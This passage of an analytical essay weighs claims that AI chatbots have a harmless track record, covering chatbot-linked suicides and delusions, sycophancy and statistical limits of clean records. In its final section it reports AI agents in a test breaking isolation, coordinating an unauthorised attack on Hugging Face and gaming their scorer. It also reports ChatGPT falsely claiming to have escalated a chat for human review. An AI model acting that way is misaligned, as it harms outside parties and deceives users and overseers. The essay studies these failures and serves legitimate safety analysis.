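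The favourable reading better fits the default model and the protections for teenagers. The evidence for tolerance is much stronger for GPT-4o between October 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI's own evidence showed that it had a safer model. Even then, the public record doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI lowered a standard to keep GPT-4o, so it doesn't establish normalization of deviance in Vaughan's sense. The test is harder to apply to Character.AI, which promised in general terms to take safety seriously but gave less detail about what its chatbots should do.

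### What could internal documents settle?

The most useful documents would be those from the week of 7 August 2025. If safety staff warned against restoring GPT-4o and managers overruled them because users were cancelling subscriptions, that would be strong evidence that OpenAI tolerated a known risk. If nobody had yet compared the two models on conversations with people in distress, the decision would look careless but wouldn't show such tolerance.

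Documents from the following months could show when OpenAI first saw the clinicians' results and whether anyone proposed retiring GPT-4o sooner. They might also show the failure rate OpenAI considered acceptable for a deployed model. If OpenAI raised that limit after GPT-4o exceeded it, that would meet the third condition. If OpenAI had instead set a retirement date early and kept the model only to give dependent users time to adjust, the favourable reading would be much more convincing.

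The switching system's records could also help, because OpenAI was relying on the system to make GPT-4o safer. They should show how often it passed messages to another model, and could show whether it ever did so with Wan's messages about confusion and lost time. If the system rarely switched models for anyone, the families' lawyers would want to know whether OpenAI's staff had noticed.

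## Do these harms refute the claim of an uneventful record?

The no-harm claim is the easiest of the four to test, because it is false if a chatbot contributed to even one death, regardless of who was to blame or what OpenAI's staff knew.

### Has a chatbot seriously hurt anybody?

Someone can doubt every reported case and still have to give up the claim. Suppose there are 24 linked deaths, and a sceptic gives each one only a 10% chance that a chatbot contributed to it. (The number is illustrative. The Star counted more than two dozen lawsuits against chatbot makers by May 2026, but some of them concerned breakdowns, stalking or shootings.) For any one death, the chance that a chatbot played no part is 0.9. If the cases are independent, the chance that chatbots played no part in any of them is 0.9 multiplied by itself 24 times, or about 8%. The chance that they contributed to at least one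 is therefore:

1 − 0.9^24 ≈ 0.92

So the sceptic should be 92% confident that the no-harm claim is false, even while thinking that each family is probably wrong.

But the cases aren't independent, because some doubts apply to all of them. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* argues that blaming a technology is misguided, since a suicidal impulse can be sudden and have little to do with any outside push. It gives the example of a woman who nearly died on a night when she hadn't at first planned to harm herself. John Wihbey, a professor of media and technology, says more generally in Northeastern University's *Can an AI chatbot be held liable in cases of death?* (2026) that it is "not that easy to prove" how a technology harmed a particular person. If conversations with chatbots can't contribute to suicide, none of the 24 cases is genuine.

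Suppose the sceptic thinks there is a 50% chance that chatbots can contribute to suicide. If they can, the chance that one contributed to any given death must be 20% to keep the overall figure for each death at 10%. The chance of at least one genuine case then falls from 92% to 50%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of shared doubt.

| Chance that chatbots can contribute to suicide | Chance for each death, if they can | Chance that they contributed to at least one |
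|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 92% |
| 80% | 12.5% | 77% |
| 50% | 20% | 50% |
| 20% | 50% | 20% |
| 10% | 100% | 10% |

However, shared doubt does not reduce the expected number of deaths to which a chatbot contributed, which is 2.4 in every row. In the bottom row, there is a 90% chance that chatbots contributed to none of the deaths and a 10% chance that they contributed to all 24. A sceptic who relies on doubts about the mechanism must accept that if those doubts are wrong, the harm is probably much larger.

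There also seems to be little reason to doubt that a chatbot's words can contribute to a suicide. The Massachusetts courts accepted that a person's words can when they convicted Michelle Carter, and nobody has explained why a chatbot's could not. The chatbots in these cases allegedly gave practical help and discouraged people from telling their families, among other things, and a sceptic would have to believe that none of this could make a difference. Techdirt's point about sudden impulses is a good reason to doubt that a chatbot was the only cause, but if a crisis can pass quickly, a reply that prevents an interruption or makes it easier to act is especially dangerous.

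The 10% figure is also too low for the best-documented case, Adam Raine's death. Based on the chats quoted so far, ChatGPT more likely than not contributed to his death, and that alone makes the no-harm claim more likely false than true.

The claim also covers serious injuries, so a defender would need an innocent explanation for Bowen Wan's death, for the patient who cited ChatGPT when he refused an antipsychotic, and for Allan Brooks's three weeks of believing that the world was in danger. The no-harm claim is almost certainly false, even though no court has yet found that a chatbot caused a death.

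### Is the no-catastrophe claim a clarification or a retreat?

A few dozen separate suicides don't amount to a catastrophe of the kind that Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng were denying.

The February 2026 mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, which left eight people dead, is closer to a counterexample. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account months earlier because of posts describing gun violence. If ChatGPT had helped cause the attack, it would have contributed to a mass killing, though still not to a society-wide disaster. But the public debate has mostly been about whether OpenAI should have warned the police, which is a different question from whether ChatGPT helped make the attacker dangerous.

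The no-catastrophe claim therefore still stands. But people who now make it may be retreating from a broader claim, which can be checked against what they said before the deaths became known. LeCun was already talking about pathogens and cyberattacks in 2023, so he would not be retreating if he said the same today. Michael Schwarz, however, set his standard at a thousand dollars of damage, so it would be a retreat to say now that he had only meant catastrophes.

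These harms also weaken the claim as a reason to worry less about future AI. Suppose a commentator argued in 2023 that people should worry less because chatbots had hurt nobody. After the deaths, he draws the same conclusion from the fact that chatbots have caused no catastrophe. His new premise is true, but he has lost part of his evidence. If the absence of harms short of catastrophe reassured him, he should be less reassured now that some have occurred. If his confidence hasn't changed at all, it was probably never based on the record.

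### Is a low rate good enough?

The claim that serious harm is rare is harder to judge because nobody has measured how often it happens. The hospital studies found one or two recorded cases of worsened or chatbot-linked psychosis per 10,000 psychiatric patients, and national suicide statistics rule out only a very large effect. Serious harm is plausibly rare per user, but chatbots could also be contributing to hundreds of deaths a year that nobody connects with them.

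Cars are far too low a standard for judging chatbots, though defenders of new technologies often point out that cars kill many people and almost nobody wants to ban them. At a rate of 10 deaths a year per 100,000 people, which is not an unusual road toll for a country to tolerate, a product with 800 million users could contribute to 80,000 deaths a year. That is more than the roughly 72,000 suicides expected among those users at the global rate of about 9 per 100,000, so a chatbot could contribute to every one of those suicides and still compare well with cars.

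Cars are also a poor example of a technology the public simply learned to live with. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility in the early decades of motoring. Standards and expectations took more than a century to develop. Drivers now need licences, investigators examine serious crashes, and governments count the dead. Anyone who wants chatbots judged like cars should also want similar safeguards for them.

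Medicines are a closer comparison, because the same drug can help most patients and kill a few who react badly. Regulators approve some drugs knowing this will happen, but only after trials that measure both benefits and harms. Doctors can also steer vulnerable patients to other treatments, and the leaflet lists the known risks. General chatbots reached hundreds of millions of people without any of these safeguards. A drug company with no estimate of how many patients its product killed would not get approval by arguing that the number was probably small.

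The families' objection goes further, because even a low rate of harm can be unfair if the people harmed never accepted the risk. Juliana Peralta was 13, and children can't meaningfully agree to such a risk. Suzanne Adams wasn't part of her son's conversations with ChatGPT. Before August 2025, OpenAI hadn't warned adult users that its safeguards could weaken over a long conversation, and someone who is becoming deluded would struggle to weigh a warning anyway. The benefits also go mostly to other people, such as programmers who save an hour a day with ChatGPT, and don't compensate the families for their losses.

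But consent can't be the whole test. Pedestrians never agreed to the risk from cars, and everyone imposes small risks on strangers. People usually accept such risks if they benefit from the same arrangement and those creating the danger take reasonable precautions. On that view, the objection doesn't show that OpenAI should withdraw ChatGPT, but it does show that OpenAI can't answer a family by pointing to its satisfied users if it could have prevented the death with only a modest burden on those users.

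"Reasonable" precautions are hard to define because precautions can harm people too. Techdirt's *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* argues that chatbot companies face "the same impossible tradeoffs" that social media companies have faced for years. If a chatbot alerted the police whenever someone mentioned suicide, some users would be rescued, but others would learn not to mention it. Alice Carrier already avoided crisis lines because she expected them to call the police or hang up. But this argument doesn't excuse telling a teenager to hide his distress from his family, since it's hard to think of any user whom that advice would protect.

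The deaths don't refute the claim that serious harms are rare. That claim is plausible, but nobody has shown that it is true or measured the benefits against the harms.

### Did developers catch the problems early?

The caught-early claim depends on how developers responded. It holds for the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, which OpenAI withdrew within days.

The claim is much weaker for faults that appear in long, private conversations. Daily Citizen's *AI Company Rushed Safety Testing, Contributed to Teen's Death, Parents Allege* describes the Raines' allegation that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o's safety almost entirely with one-off prompts. They also say that GPT-4o, when given the same tests as GPT-5, correctly identified self-harm content only 73.5% of the time. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, but its admission about long conversations is consistent with the complaint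 about one-off prompts.

A supporter of gradual release could reply that the process is working as intended, because laboratory tests can't find every fault and real use reveals the rest. That may be right about how developers discover faults. But a supporter who argues this can no longer claim that the stakes were low, because the faults came to light through people who were already in danger.

Discovering a fault also doesn't mean a developer will fix it. According to The Star, the lawyer Meetali Jain told the parents of a young man who died after taking drug advice from ChatGPT that publicity hadn't changed OpenAI's course but a lawsuit could. Jain brings such suits, so she has an interest in saying this, but the dates mostly support her claim. Character.AI's restrictions and ChatGPT's parental controls both followed lawsuits. If developers act mainly when sued, the courts deserve much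 of the credit that people who make the caught-early claim give to gradual release.

Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, about a dozen OpenAI employees reportedly debated whether to alert the authorities to the attacker's account, and some of them saw signs of possible real-world violence. The company's leaders decided that the account didn't meet their threshold of a credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm. After the attack, OpenAI changed its guidelines on contacting the police. The decision not to report the account is easy to condemn in hindsight, but many people write violent stories and never hurt anyone, and a lower threshold would send police to many of their homes. Still, the company noticed the problem early and didn't do enough about it.

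The claim that problems are caught early is therefore false as a generalization. Gradual release catches faults that irritate many users at once and that a developer can easily reverse. It is much less reliable when the harm happens to one person at a time and that person doesn't complain, either because they are grateful to the chatbot or because they have died.

### How much can a clean record prove?

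Many people who describe the record as clean want to draw a conclusion about future models. Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how much a clean record can prove. If something hasn't happened in *n* independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its rate is below about 3/*n*.

If an event has probability *p* in each trial, the chance of no such event in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The rule takes the highest *p* still reasonably compatible with a clean record to be the value that makes this chance 5%. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

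A chatbot can get a perfect score on a large safety test and still do a good deal of harm. Suppose a developer runs 3,000 realistic test conversations with suicidal users and finds no dangerous replies. The true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning, and each has one such conversation, that rate would mean 1,200 dangerous replies a week.

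The rule of three applies only while the count is zero. After one event, the upper limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and after two, to about 6.3/*n*. In 2022, someone might have hoped that ChatGPT would reach 500 million users without contributing to a single death, which would have put the limit for deaths at about 1 in 167 million users. Anyone who accepts that it contributed to even one death can no longer make that argument. An upper limit can still be calculated, but this now requires a reliable count of the harms, which nobody has.

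Calculating a limit from zero known deaths also assumes that any death would have come to light. If only one in ten would, the limit rises tenfold, to 30/*n*. Psychiatric Times (2025) reported that there had been no known systematic monitoring of chatbot harms or research into them. The apparently quiet years before 2025 are therefore weak evidence that little was going wrong.

There have still been no catastrophes, but it's unclear what to count as a trial, and the choice can justify almost any level of confidence in safety. ChatGPT has been available for about four years. If each year is a trial, there are too few for the shortcut to be accurate, and the exact calculation shows only that the yearly risk of catastrophe is probably below 53%. If each conversation is a trial, there have been many billions, and the upper limit on the risk per conversation is so low that it looks like proof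 of safety.

Counting conversations gives the more misleading answer. Conversations with the same model aren't independent, because a fault in the model is present in all of them. And if a catastrophe would require an ability no released model has had, such as designing a new pathogen unaided, none of the billions of conversations so far tested for it.

For a past record to predict future behavior, the system also has to stay the same, and chatbots change with each new model. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-4o gave delusional replies more often than the older GPT-4 Turbo, so GPT-4 Turbo's record would have been a poor guide to its successor. GPT-4o's failures don't prove that a newer model will repeat them either, and GPT-5.4 did much better in the same test. Each new model therefore needs its own evidence, whether the earlier record was good or bad.

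### Are these harms early alignment failures?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think the harms are a warning about future systems because chatbots kept feeding delusions while their developers were trying to make them stop, not because small harms tend to grow into large ones. They make this argument in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, written in August 2025 and published on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They acknowledge that chatbots have also done a lot of good, such as helping to diagnose illnesses that had puzzled doctors.

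Yudkowsky and Soares observe that a chatbot will readily agree that it shouldn't encourage psychosis, and can explain how to avoid doing so, but will then tell a user who is losing touch with reality that he is brilliant. They conclude that training a model to recognise good behaviour doesn't reliably make it behave well. They think training produces a rough substitute for what the developer wanted, and the difference may show only in unusual situations. A more capable model could have the same defect and be able to do far more damage.

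They answer the objection about vulnerable users by imagining a man called John. John agrees that it is harmful to tell friends on the edge of psychosis that they are geniuses uncovering the secrets of the universe, but he tells his own friends exactly that. Nobody should give John great power, and his friends' existing fragility would not excuse him. This is a good reply to people who think that background rates settle the matter. About 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point, so many of ChatGPT's users would have had one anyway. That affects how much harm can be attributed to ChatGPT, but it doesn't make its replies any better.

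The website also reports that journalists at The New York Times tested the second chatbot, which had contradicted Allan Brooks's theory, and found that it too could start encouraging delusions. This makes Brooks's escape look luckier, since the chatbot had done well with him partly because it was starting a new conversation.

The argument is weaker on how hard developers were trying. Yudkowsky and Soares cite two versions of the standing instructions that OpenAI gave ChatGPT in April 2025. The first told it to match the user's "vibe" and tone. Three days later, after the complaints, a new version told it to avoid flattery. The change shows that OpenAI tried to fix the problem, but also that it had asked for something close to flattery in the first place. It is unsurprising that a model trained on users' approval and told to match their mood would agree with them, so OpenAI got roughly what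 it had trained for.

ChatGPT also told Brooks falsely that it had escalated his conversation for human review, which is harder to explain that way. Nobody at OpenAI asked it to do this, and it's not obvious why training on users' ratings would have led it to. Replies like that are better evidence for the view that training produces behaviour its developers neither chose nor expected.

When Yudkowsky and Soares wrote, OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time in a test designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. Yudkowsky and Soares expected more such progress and said they wouldn't be surprised if companies mostly solved sycophancy. But they predicted that developers would suppress one visible symptom after another without fixing the underlying cause. Later results fit that prediction fairly well, since newer models improved on some faults but not on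 others.

But the results would also fit if developers were getting better at an ordinary engineering job, with some setbacks. If continued bad behaviour counts as evidence of a deep fault, and improvement counts as a patch over it, nothing in the chatbot record could count against the theory. A fairer test would be whether a fix carries over to problems nobody trained for. For example, if teaching a model not to flatter people also made it more honest about its own abilities, that would suggest developers had changed more than the flattery.

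Soares also told The Guardian that Adam Raine's case showed a fundamental problem with controlling the technology (Milmo, 2025, *Warning over mental health impact of AI chatbots*). Even if he is right, the chatbot cases don't show that a model has plans of its own. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that chatbots aren't strategic about causing psychosis. They note that when ChatGPT had a wealthy hedge fund manager under its influence, it didn't try to persuade him to pay vulnerable people to talk to it. The future system they fear would pursue its aims across many situations, whereas the chatbots in these cases mostly followed the conversation they were in.

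### Are they ordinary product harms?

In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "AI psychosis" as an effect that emerged when people and a new technology interacted, much as cars and social media had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone. They add that other widely predicted harms, such as AI manipulating elections, had not materialised. On this view, the risks arise when companies deploy AI, so society can reduce them through choices about deployment, without first solving the general problem of giving a machine the right goals.

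They accept that a model can act against its developer's intentions, but they dispute that we can infer much from this about the risk of a future catastrophe. Their Knight essay calls that risk speculative, meaning that we don't know whether the true risk is zero, but might find out with more research. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question.

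The two sides could therefore disagree about whether chatbot harms are useful evidence. They seem modestly useful. They show that a model can pass its developer's tests, reach hundreds of millions of people and then misbehave in ways that take months to reduce. That should worry anyone who relies on a system's record in less important roles before giving it more important ones. But a lonely teenager can't test a chatbot the way an organisation can, so ChatGPT's failures with teenagers are weaker evidence about what a bank or a power company would allow.

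They also predicted that AI would not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests, and this prediction may hold up less well. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply on LessWrong, classes their forecasts about persuasion as false or likely to prove false soon. The deaths linked to chatbots don't settle the question, because in most of them the chatbot allegedly reinforced a wish the person already had, which is easier than persuading someone who starts out opposed. If the prediction is wrong, future chatbots could harm people who were not vulnerable to begin with.

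Some critics who see these as product harms are much harsher on the companies than Narayanan and Kapoor. Center for Humane Technology's *Seven New Lawsuits Filed* describes chatbots as "intentionally designed to induce emotional attachment and dependency in users". OpenAI says it doesn't try to hold people's attention. The centre's policy director, a technical expert in the Garcia and Raine cases, writes of "reckless design practices" in Tech Policy Press' *Reckless Race for AI Market Share Forces Dangerous Products on Millions*. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 objects that OpenAI writes about its own design choices as if they were a natural phenomenon to which the world had to adapt. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames avoidable harms from language models on reckless experiments in pursuit of superintelligence.

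Like these critics, Yudkowsky and Soares blame the companies, but the two sides disagree about whether the companies could easily have done better. If OpenAI knew how to build a safer chatbot and didn't bother, the remedy is liability and regulation, and the deaths are little evidence about whether more capable AI can be controlled. If OpenAI tried and couldn't, fining it won't give it the ability to build one.

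OpenAI could have withheld GPT-4o from paying users in August 2025, and it could have offered adults an emergency contact years earlier. It probably couldn't have guaranteed that GPT-4o would stay safe through thousands of messages, because even newer models still give more delusional replies as conversations get longer. It is reasonable to call these deaths product harms that an alignment failure made worse. They are some evidence that developers don't fully control their products, but weak evidence that such a failure will end in catastrophe.

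### The attack on Hugging Face

The most direct challenge in 2026 to the claim of an uneventful record came from a cyberattack rather than from harm to users in distress. In July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by using software) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and they seem to have been mainly trying to fool the software that scored them. The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They took no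 payment, but they had only six days on site, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. OpenAI published its own findings on the same day, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

The attack happened during an OpenAI test, so it doesn't refute the claim if the claim covers only released products. But a test is supposed to be a less critical setting where faults do no harm, and this one ended with a break-in at another company. The agents' behaviour also resembles that of Yudkowsky and Soares's John. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined in anyway. The attack is therefore better evidence for worries about future systems than the chatbot deaths are. It also involved sustained, coordinated action, and there was no vulnerable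 person whose history could explain the outcome. One of the investigators, giving a personal view on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot".

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and the ability to run the models themselves. Wijk and colleagues had some of this access, including more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. No outside team appears to have had comparable access to OpenAI's records of a chatbot-linked death.
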